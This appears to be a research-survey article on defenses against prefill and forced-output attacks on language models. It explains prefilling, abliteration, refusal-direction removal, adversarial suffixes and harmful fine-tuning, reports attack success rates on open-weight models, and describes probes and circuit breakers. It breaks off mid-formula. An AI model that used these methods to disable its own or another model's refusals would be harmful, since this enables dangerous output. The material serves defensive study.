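# Representation-Level Safety Defenses Against Prefilled and Forced Outputs

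## What are prefilled and forced outputs, and why do they defeat ordinary refusal training?

Representation-level safety defenses try to stop a language model from producing harmful text by reading or altering the numbers it computes internally, whereas a content filter checks the words that go in or come out. Much of the interest in these defenses comes from a weakness in how developers make models safe. A model that refuses a dangerous request will often answer it if an attacker writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there, which is called a prefill attack. Related attacks force more of the output, in some cases by limiting which words the model can choose at every step.

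### How a model writes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 such steps. For a request x, the token at step t comes from the distribution

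P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

so it depends on the request and on all of the reply so far. The formula has no term for who chose the earlier tokens.

The model receives a conversation as one long text. The chat template formats this text, placing special marker tokens where each turn begins and ends. The markers that open the assistant's turn (the model's reply) are called the assistant header. In ordinary use, the text ends right after this header and the model generates from there.

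A language model processes text through a stack of layers to produce next-token probabilities. At each token position the model holds a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer updates that vector, partly by using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at one layer for one position is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model used in many studies of these defenses, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 300-token reply involves nearly ten thousand activations. Only the last layer's vectors are converted directly into next-token probabilities. The others are intermediate results, which anyone running the model can read or change while it runs.

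A pretrained model, called a base model, continues the text it is given, whether or not that text is harmful. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in two steps. First, supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example replies, some of which refuse harmful requests. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates its own replies, and developers adjust its weights (the parameters that determine its activations) to make high-scoring replies more likely. Refusal training is the part of this process that makes "I cannot help with that" the likely reply to a harmful request.

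Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define the attack on this process formally. The attacker sets the first k reply tokens to a chosen prefix ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ, and sampling starts one step later:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

Prefilling changes neither the user's request nor the model's weights. It also has legitimate uses, such as resuming an answer that was cut off or controlling the format of a reply, which is why some companies offer it as a feature.

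### Four levels of control

How hard a defense has to work depends on how much of the generation the attacker controls.

| Level of control | What the attacker sets | What ordinary sampling still settles |
|---|---|---|
| Opening tokens | A short prefix, from a few tokens to a sentence | Everything after the prefix |
| Deep prefill | Dozens to thousands of tokens, already well into a harmful answer | The continuation |
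| Constraints on every token | A rule, such as a grammar, that forbids some tokens at each step | The choice among permitted tokens |
| Access to activations or weights | The computation itself | Whatever the attacker leaves alone |

Constrained decoding is generation under a rule that forbids some tokens. At each step t, the software sets the probability of every token outside the permitted set Aₜ to zero and rescales the rest. A prefill of k tokens is a special case in which Aₜ contains one token at each of the first k steps and the whole vocabulary afterwards. The model can still refuse after the prefill ends, but under a constraint that lasts the whole reply, it can refuse only if the rule permits the words of a refusal.

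Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, has all four levels, since the sampling loop runs on their own machine. Customers of hosted services get what the provider allows, and providers have moved in different directions. An older Anthropic documentation page, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, called prefilling a "powerful technique" for steering replies, but the company has since withdrawn it from its newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 return an error for prefills. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which covers the company's strongest public models, report the same for the current generation. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception. The *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* says that it accepts a prefill when its reasoning mode is off, while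 its successor does not. Google seems to have taken the same course, though the evidence is second-hand. The documentation of EvoLink, a reseller, says that Gemini 3.5 and later models return an error when a request ends with a model turn.

Several companies that publish model weights still offer prefilling on their own servers. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* includes a beta setting that forces the answer to start with the caller's text, and another field for the reasoning that comes before the answer. Moonshot's documentation for Kimi calls the same feature Partial Mode and uses Kimi K3.1 Pro as the default example. Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases* and Alibaba Cloud's documentation for its Qwen models describe equivalents, and Huawei Cloud offers prefix completion on a hosted DeepSeek model. Withdrawing the feature would not protect a model that anyone can download, but it would inconvenience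 an attacker who lacks the hardware to run the largest models. A provider that hosts a model can also filter its inputs and outputs, although DeepSeek applies the stricter of its two review settings only if the caller turns it on.

At some companies, customers can constrain every token more easily than they can prefill a reply. Anthropic advises developers who used prefills to control the output format to switch to structured outputs, which make the reply follow a format the caller specifies. Providers commonly enforce such formats through constrained decoding. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects prefills and forced calls to external tools, but most customers can still use structured outputs with it. DeepSeek offers a JSON mode and, in beta, tool calls that must match the caller's schema. Customers of hosted models are limited to the formats the provider supports, while people who run a model locally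 can impose any rule.

In practice, direct access to activations and weights comes with an open-weight model. Hosted fine-tuning services give weaker access, since the customer supplies training examples and the provider updates the weights.

### How recent open-weight models hold up

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test of prefilling so far. They tried 23 kinds of prefill, in five variants each, on 50 open-weight models from six providers. The main test set contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains harmful output. Two other language models judged the answers, and an answer counted as harmful only if both judges' scores met the threshold.

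The most effective kind of prefill for each model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 74% on GLM-4.7 and above 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. The ASR approached 100% for nearly every model when an attack counted as successful if any of the 115 prefills worked on a request.

Even a fairly weak attack could produce that last figure, because if each attempt had an independent 5% chance, 115 attempts would succeed at least once 99.7% of the time. Struppek and colleagues controlled for this by also sending each request 115 times without a prefill. Most of the large recent models held up reasonably well, though DeepSeek-R1 gave way on 83% of requests. The prefill therefore raises the success rate beyond what repetition alone achieves, and the best-single-kind figures, which allow five tries per request, are a better guide to how much.

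Some models resisted. Attacks on the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, which reasons before answering, succeeded on 75% of requests across all 115 prefills, but on only about a third with the most effective single kind of prefill. A prefill tailored to that model raised the second figure to 55%. Attacks on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 25% of requests when the prefill was in its reasoning stage and on at least 99% when it was in the final answer. Larger models in a family were not generally more resistant. Several other reasoning models produced harmful material while reasoning and then refused. Struppek and colleagues reasonably counted those cases as successful attacks, since the reasoning often contained step-by-step instructions that a local user can read.

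They also compared prefilling with abliteration, an edit to the weights that removes the direction in activation space that refusal depends on. Abliterated versions of three of the models had ASRs between 78% and 98%, roughly what the full set of prefills achieved on the unedited versions. A separate model judging the quality of the answers preferred the abliterated ones in 86% to 92% of comparisons for the two Qwen3-Next models, but the prefilled ones in 87% for GPT-OSS-120B. For some models, then, prefilling gives an attacker nearly everything that editing the weights would, with almost no effort.

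### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its output, a condition they call shallow safety alignment. Their experiments used the base and safety-trained versions of two small models of the time, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Later work on prefilling has largely adopted their explanation.

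Refusals in these models were very uniform. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then prefilled the base models, which had no safety training, with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of requests that produced harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. A base model already continues a refusal as a refusal, because text on the internet does. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making the opening phrase likely, without changing the rest of the model's output distribution.

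To test this, they fed harmful answers to the 330 instructions, one token at a time, to both the base model and the safety-trained model. At each position, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which measures how much the distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once the text is some way into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicts the next token much as the base model would.

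A small calculation shows how this can look like safety. Write h for a harmful answer and h₁ for its first token. Then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can push the product to zero by pushing only the first factor to zero, even if the second stays at one. This goes unnoticed in ordinary use because the model never emits h₁. A prefill supplies h₁, so the probability of the rest of the output depends only on the second factor.

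Qi and colleagues found that the safety-trained Llama produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases when the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, compared with nearly zero without an attack. The rate rose to 51.5% at 10 tokens, 56.1% at 20 and 57.0% at 40. It levels off well below 100%, so some of the training's effect extends past the opening tokens. Struppek and colleagues used a different judge and far more attempts per request, so comparing their rates with these does not measure progress between 2024 and 2026.

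Nothing in the usual training process discourages the shortcut. People who write example replies do not write answers that begin with bomb-making instructions and then stop to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model generates itself, and once those reliably open with a refusal, the model almost never gets trained on how to continue after a harmful opening.

### Training on refusals after a harmful prefix

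Qi and colleagues' remedy follows from that diagnosis: show the model the missing examples. Each one consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The training text gives the request, then the first k tokens of the harmful answer, then the refusal, with no transition between them. The objective is to minimize

α · E[−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

where E denotes an average over the training data. The first term rewards refusing after the harmful prefix. The second uses harmless requests x′ with the model's own original replies y′, to keep its everyday behavior in place. They set α to 0.2. Half of the time k was zero, an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They needed only 256 harmful examples, which they applied to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat model.

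The success rate of a 5-token prefill fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of a 40-token prefill from 57.0% to 4.5%. Divergence from the base model, measured at each token position, rose at later tokens, as intended. The benefit partly extended to attacks that don't touch the reply. The success rate of GCG, an automated search for a string that makes a model comply when added to the request, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark. General usefulness fell only slightly, from a 51.8% win rate against a reference model to 49.5%.

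This training is the text-level baseline that activation-based methods have to beat. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models with this kind of training on much longer prefills and found that refusal rates fell as the prefills got longer, to about 40% on average at 500 tokens. They looked for a refusal phrase within the next 50 tokens, a stricter test than asking whether the output was harmful. Models without the training almost never refused at that depth, so it still helps, but Qi and colleagues used prefixes of at most 100 tokens, and refusal generalizes only partly to longer ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an arms race between the depth of the attack and the depth of the alignment.

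Harmful-prefix training protects less well against changes to the weights. Fine-tuning the original Llama on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps, and the model with harmful-prefix training also remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning objective that holds the first few output tokens close to their original probabilities. Training on harmful examples with this objective resulted in an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for standard fine-tuning. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can impose the objective on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the model can train it without the objective.

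A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so every defense also needs to be tested for over-refusal, the rate at which it refuses harmless requests. Researchers measure this with sets such as XSTest, whose harmless prompts superficially resemble dangerous ones. Harmful-prefix training did not increase over-refusal in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on Gemma-2-9B. The model refused 12.8% of XSTest prompts with this training and 14.0% without it.

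### The case for acting on activations

Developers using text-level training have to anticipate the ways an attacker might elicit a harmful answer, such as prefixes of different lengths or different kinds of disguise. The argument for working inside the model is that many of these attacks may lead to the same internal states. A model halfway through instructions for a nerve agent has to represent something about nerve agents and about giving instructions, regardless of which attack was used. A defense that recognizes or disrupts those states would not need prior examples of the attack.

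Some evidence favors this view. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier once, on a model's activations from ordinary and harmful conversations. It stopped nearly all of their deep prefills and cut the average success rate of well-known prompt attacks from over 50% to below 3%, even though those attacks alter the request, not the reply. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked the activations through a prefill token by token. By the end, the signal associated with refusing had fallen to the level of a harmless request, while the signal that marks content as harmful was still above that level. If this view is right, the information a defense needs survives the attack but loses its connection to the model's behavior.

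There are reasons to doubt these defenses. Yang and colleagues note that being able to read something from a model's activations does not establish that it influences what the model does, so a good detector may not provide a good way to change the output. The prompt attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, including GCG, are general-purpose methods that predate the defense. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense, can search for harmful text whose activations resemble those of harmless text, and the argument from shared internal states fails to the extent that such text exists. Harmless text can also share internal states with harmful text, as a toxicology lecture might with a poisoning manual, and a defense that cannot separate them will refuse too many harmless requests.

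## What happens inside a model when someone else writes its opening words?

A defense that works on activations needs a signal it can still detect after an attacker has written the start of the reply. Researchers have looked for two, one that the content is harmful and one that the model is about to refuse. Under a prefill, the harmfulness signal lasts longer than the refusal signal, but most of the evidence comes from small models, and the results depend on which token position is measured.

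### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. For each layer and each of those positions, they took a difference of means:

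r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

This produces many candidate vectors. The model's refusal direction is the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing little else.

To remove the direction, they took every activation x, at every layer and position, and subtracted its component along r̂, which is r scaled to length one:

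x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

With the vector r removed, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing. Adding r at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Abliteration removes r by editing the weights, and Arditi and colleagues found that this left scores on general knowledge, science and math tests nearly unchanged.

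The "refusal direction" is named for what the vector does, and it is less clear what the vector represents. The models refused the same instructions that were harmful in this experiment, so the difference between the averages does not separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the vector could stand for "harm" or "danger", and a refusal that calls yoga dangerous fits that reading.

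### Telling harmfulness apart from refusal

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Activations at the last template token before the reply clustered by whether the model went on to accept or refuse, so an accepted harmful instruction sat among the accepted harmless ones. Activations at the last token of the instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. A difference of means at that earlier position gives a harmfulness direction.

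Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot show that the two have different functions. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless instruction. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not.

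A reader of the authors' summary on the forum LessWrong questioned the second result, since answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The authors replied that the refusal direction may work quite shallowly, by making the words of a refusal more likely. If so, the model may have kept answering "No" because it is one of those words, and the result is weaker evidence about the model's judgment of harm. The first result is harder to explain this way, because a vector that only promoted refusal words would not produce "Certainly".

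It is also somewhat unclear what a reading at the end of the instruction measures. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the instruction's last token explained the readings along the harmfulness direction. Two sets of prompts could therefore appear to differ in harmfulness because they end in different tokens. The last token doesn't fully explain the readings, though, because after its effect was removed, readings from models trained on the same recipe still correlated at 0.74 on average, for most recipes.

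### What a prefill cannot change

Attention, the step in which a layer uses the vectors at earlier positions, never looks ahead in these models. If the prompt, including the assistant header, has n tokens, then for every layer l

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(x₁, …, xᵢ) for i ≤ n

A prefill occupies positions n + 1 to n + k, which do not appear in the formula, so every activation over the prompt is the same with and without the attack.

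Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, asks why a prefilled model fails to refuse even though its harm signal is unchanged. The main test model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. It refused all 100 harmful requests in ordinary use, but only 3% of them when its reply was prefilled with a short affirmative phrase. Kwon detected refusals by matching stock phrases. Because this method can mistake evasive or garbled text for compliance, Kwon also checked a sample of 50 prefilled replies. Of the 48 that were not refusals, 45 contained coherent harmful material.

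Kwon measured the harm signal by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, to score requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) at the last token of the prompt. The average score was 0.975 for requests the model answered under attack, 0.966 for harmful requests it refused, and 0.055 for harmless requests. The first two averages cover almost the same requests, because the "refused" group consists of harmful requests without the prefill, and the model answered nearly all of them once the prefill was added. The signal was strong where the attack worked, but these averages can't show whether its strength matters.

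A weaker prefill gave a better comparison, with the model refusing 41 of 70 harmful requests and answering 29. Kwon measured how well the probe's score predicted the outcome using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. The AUC was between 0.63 and 0.72, depending on the layer, while guessing would give 0.5. Neither the length of the request nor the number of alarming words in it predicted the outcome. With only 70 requests, this is moderate evidence, but it suggests that the harm signal pushes toward refusal and that a strong prefill outweighs it.

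A further check by Kwon suggests that the probe detects more than the model's coming refusal, even though it reads the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found activations that reflect that refusal. The model wrongly refused 59% of XSTest's harmless prompts, yet the probe's average score on them was only 0.23. However, the probe does depend on phrasing. Its average score was 0.97 on harmful requests in the style of its training data and 0.49 on harmful requests worded differently.

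### Where in the reply the attack takes hold

If the prompt's activations stay the same, the attack has to work through later positions. To find out which ones, Kwon attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B and added the probe's harm direction to its layer 12 activations over different parts of the reply. The test window covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens, so its first half contained the prefill and about seven tokens the model generated.

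| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| The whole window | 41% |
| The first half | 42% |
| The second half, at double strength | 6% |
| The onset token alone | 9% |

The effect comes entirely from the early part of the reply, but a single token is not enough to produce it. The amount added at each position also has to pass a threshold, since halving it across the whole window restored no refusals.

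Any large disturbance to a model's activations might restore refusal, so the harm direction has to be compared with random vectors. In a related run at the same layer and strength, the harm direction restored refusal on 48% of requests, while random vectors of equal length restored it on 14% on average, with individual vectors ranging from 0% to 60%. The harm direction therefore has an effect of its own, but some of the restored refusal comes from disruption alone. Replacing the entire activation at the start of the reply with the average for harmful prompts brought refusals to 100%, but Kwon discarded this result because the average for harmless prompts did the same.

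Kwon ran two follow-up tests that are relevant to longer attacks. In the first, adding the harm direction only to the tokens the model wrote itself, and not to the prefill, restored refusal on at most 3% of requests. The second showed that the prefill's length and tone also matter. At a fixed strength, the method restored refusal on 86% of requests after a one-word opening, but on only 6% to 12% after an opening that promised detailed instructions. Kwon did not test prefills of hundreds of tokens, but this trend suggests that a fixed correction may work poorly against them.

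Kwon got better results with a different vector, the difference between the model's average activations early in a reply when it refuses in ordinary use and when it complies under attack. Adding this vector to the first half of an attacked reply raised refusals from about zero to 74%, while random vectors of the same length restored none. Kwon computed the vector on 260 requests and tested it on 100 others. On harmless requests with the same prefill, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. Results were similar in Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, with 69% refusals for the difference vector and 2% for random vectors.

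Kwon contrasts this "refuse-state" with a single direction, but as described it is also one vector, taken from replies rather than prompts. It contains whatever distinguishes a model already writing an apology from one already writing instructions. The experiment shows that this difference is enough to switch the reply from one to the other, but not that the vector isolates a decision about safety.

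### Ordinary continuation or a suppressed safety mechanism

A prefill might work by suppressing a safety mechanism that would otherwise fire, or the model might simply continue the prefilled text as it would any other text. The difference matters when choosing a defense, because a defense could restore a suppressed mechanism by removing the suppression.

Kwon tested this by cutting attention from the early generated positions back to the prefill, so the model could no longer use the attacker's words directly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Cutting the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt left refusals at 1% and harmful content at 50%. Cutting attention to the prefill later in the reply had almost no effect. The cut cannot change the first generated token, which is computed directly from the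 activation at the last prefill token, so the test only covers how the attack continues after that token.

To test whether refusals returned because a safety mechanism had recovered, Kwon repeated the cut on the base version of the model, which has no refusal mechanism to suppress. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when the cut was elsewhere. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control. A model that never learned to refuse depends on the prefill in much the same way as one that did, which suggests that the effect comes from ordinary continuation. Qi and colleagues had seen the same tendency when they prefilled base models with a refusal phrase and the models went on refusing.

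Safety training still has some effect after the cut. When the cut lowered the probability of the compliant continuation, about 24% of the lost probability moved to refusal words in the safety-trained model, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon's data don't show whether this small shift toward refusal comes from a mechanism that the prefill had been suppressing or is just the model's default. Three quarters of the attacked replies still contained no refusal after the cut, so the attack works only partly through direct attention to the prefill.

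### Following both signals through the reply

Yang and colleagues measured what happens at the positions that Kwon's prompt reading leaves out. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how a small change in an activation at one layer would change the model's final-layer activations on average, and hence which words it favors. With it they found directions that correspond to refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and to harmfulness words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They scored each activation by its cosine similarity c with a direction, then standardized the score against harmless conversations:

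z = (c − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over 500 harmless prompts and their replies. A score of 0 is the harmless average, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it.

Yang and colleagues tracked 572 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, all with the same short prefill. Of these, 383 succeeded and 189 failed. At layer 19 of 32, the average scores were as follows.

| Signal and outcome | Start of prefill | End of prefill | Average while the model writes on |
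|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, attack succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal, attack failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness, attack succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness, attack failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In successful attacks, the refusal score fell by more than half over the prefill, while the harmfulness score fell by about a sixth. The average refusal score was still somewhat above the harmless level at the end of the prefill, contrary to Yang and colleagues' summary, and came close to that level only once the model was writing freely.

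Some of this pattern may come from the words themselves. Kwon found that a reading at a forced position partly reflects the token at that position. Along the harm direction, the start of an ordinary refusal scored 2.80 and the start of an attacked reply scored 0.22. A harmless phrase about a fun fact, forced onto the same harmful requests, scored −0.82. The falling scores within Yang and colleagues' prefill could also partly reflect its cheerful wording. The scores during free writing have a similar problem, since failed attacks often end in refusals, which contain many refusal words.

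The gap in refusal scores at the end of the prefill is better evidence. The score was 0.72 for successful attacks and 1.66 for failed ones, and the prefill's wording can't explain the difference because every request had the same prefill. But the gap was already there at the first prefill token, so some requests began with a stronger refusal signal and kept it. These measurements show that the signal is associated with the outcome, but they don't establish that losing it causes an attack to succeed.

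Kwon's harm measurement stays fixed because it is taken at the last token of the prompt, and later text cannot change that token's activation. Yang and colleagues measure a new activation at each token of the reply, and each one depends on the prefill. The two results are compatible because information about the harmful request remains in the prompt's activations, where later positions can still use it, while the reply's activations carry less and less of the tendency to refuse.

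The two studies differ on whether a strong harm signal protects against the attack. In Kwon's test with a weak prefill, refused requests tended to have higher harm scores. In Yang and colleagues' data, the harmfulness score at the assistant header was slightly higher for requests where the attack succeeded (3.80) than where it failed (3.38). Their requests come from three benchmarks, so a difference in topics could account for this. The score of 3.80 at the header can't be compared directly with the 1.55 at the first prefill token, because Yang and colleagues standardized header and reply positions separately.

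Attacks that disguise the request affect the activations differently. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B under three such attacks, none of them a prefill. The one that hides the request in computer code left both the harmfulness and the refusal signal low over the prompt, close to the level of harmless requests. But as the model wrote its answer, the activations moved away from those of harmless replies, so the harmful text was detectable in the activations even though the request had not been. Under the other two attacks, the refusal signal recovered during the reply. This seems at odds with the falling scores that Yang and colleagues found, but Chua and colleagues took each reading at the token where the signal for that attack peaked, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged over the text.

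### One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to disable most refusals. Their experiments did not rule out other directions that contribute to refusal, and later studies have found some.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. They looked for vectors whose removal makes a model answer harmful requests, whose addition makes it refuse harmless ones, and whose removal barely affects harmless answers. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such vectors in the shape of a cone:

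{λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0}

The vectors b₁ to b_N are perpendicular to one another, and N went up to five. The weakest vectors in a cone became less effective as N grew, though this decline was slower in larger Qwen2.5 models.

Perpendicular vectors can still influence each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal vector weakened the presence of another that was perpendicular to it. They then required that removing either vector leave the other's presence unchanged at every layer, and still found several that qualified. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together disabled refusal more fully than removing the difference of means. The researchers trained all of these vectors toward the same target answers, so the search may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

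*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined other kinds of refusal by computing a separate difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The form of the refusal depended on which direction was added. For example, the model might cite a policy or ask for the missing details. Removing the safety direction nearly ended refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

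Kwon also found in the weak-prefill experiment that the choice between refusing and complying is spread over several directions. The best single direction predicted that choice with an AUC of 0.73, while a probe using the whole activation reached about 0.85. Adding a direction computed from the same split restored almost no refusals under a strong prefill. Another small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, showed no gap between the single direction and the full probe, so the pattern is not universal.

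The directions for refusal and harmfulness also look more separate at some layers than at others. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions nearly coincide around layer 12 and are almost perpendicular at layer 27. A defense that needs to distinguish refusal from harmfulness has to work at a layer where the directions differ.

I don't think these results overturn the original finding, because a single direction is still useful for controlling refusal even if it is only part of the mechanism.

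### Where a defense can act

A prefill cannot change the model's activations on the prompt, so it does not affect a monitor that reads them, however long the prefill is. It also does not affect a filter that examines the request before the model replies. This protection does not extend to attacks on the request itself. Arditi and colleagues appended an adversarial string to harmful instructions for a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the refusal signal at the last prompt token fell to roughly the level of harmless instructions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized such strings to suppress one of their independent refusal directions, which succeeded on 36% of requests. An attacker can combine a disguised request with a prefill.

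A defense can also change activations during the reply, and the choice of positions affects how many harmless requests the model refuses. When Kwon added the harm direction at every position, including the prompt, the model refused 58% of harmful requests under attack but also 40% of harmless ones. When the change was restricted to the reply, it refused 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. Kwon's intervention had to act at the attacker's tokens to work. A defender can correct activations there because the defender's software processes the prefill before the model writes anything. Yang and colleagues' defense makes a correction at these tokens that depends on how much of the refusal signal is missing.

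Defenses could also use the harmfulness signal that persists in the reply, either by monitoring it to stop generation or by training the model to tie it more firmly to refusal. If prefills do work through ordinary continuation, a defense cannot simply remove the model's dependence on preceding text, because the model needs it to write coherently. The defense would instead have to make the harm signal strong enough to counteract the influence of the prefill.

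It is unclear how far these findings apply to the largest models. Kwon's detailed experiments used models with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and the results already differed at 7 billion. The safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of requests under the same prefill, and cutting attention to the prefill removed the remaining harmful content without increasing refusals. Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, refused 15%. Yang and colleagues' trajectories come from a single model with 8 billion parameters. Neither study followed these signals through a long reasoning stage, where Struppek and colleagues found that some current models produce harmful material before refusing in the final answer.

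## How do circuit breakers work, and do they hold against prefilled openings?

A prefill weakens a model's tendency to refuse, but the model's activations still reflect the harmful content. Circuit breakers disrupt those activations as the model produces harmful text, so that the text becomes incoherent whether or not the model refuses. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduced the idea and its main method, representation rerouting (RR).

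"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" argues that refusal training, and even training on known attacks, leaves the model able to write the harmful answer once an attacker gets past the refusal. Rerouting targets that ability, so developers using it collect examples of outputs the model should never produce rather than examples of attacks.

### How rerouting trains a model

Rerouting starts from a finished chat model and keeps two copies of it. One copy stays frozen. The other receives low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices that add a correction to the existing weights:

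W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, a typical value, then B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in W. Both copies of the model process the same text, and the training objective compares their activations.

The text comes from two datasets. For the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write harmful requests and answers in many categories. They dropped examples that closely matched harmful requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test on. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, including ordinary conversations, harmless prompts from XSTest and, for Llama-3, examples of refusals.

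Let h be the frozen copy's activation at some layer and token, and h′ the trained copy's activation at the same place. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

L_s = ReLU( (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖) )

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which reaches 0 when the vectors are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On text from the retain set, the loss is the ordinary distance between the two activations:

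L_r = ‖h − h′‖₂

For example, suppose the original state is the two-dimensional vector (3, 4), which has length 5. If training moves it to (4, 3), the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25, so the rerouting loss is still 0.96. If training moves it to (−4, 3), the cosine is (3×(−4) + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0, so the loss is 0.

| New state | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss | Distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
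| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

The rerouting loss falls only when the vector turns away from its original direction. Doubling the vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the loss unchanged, and turning it past perpendicular doesn't lower the loss further. The retain loss, by contrast, penalizes any change in the vector's length or direction.

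The total loss adds the two with weights that change over the T training steps:

L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, where c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α t/2T

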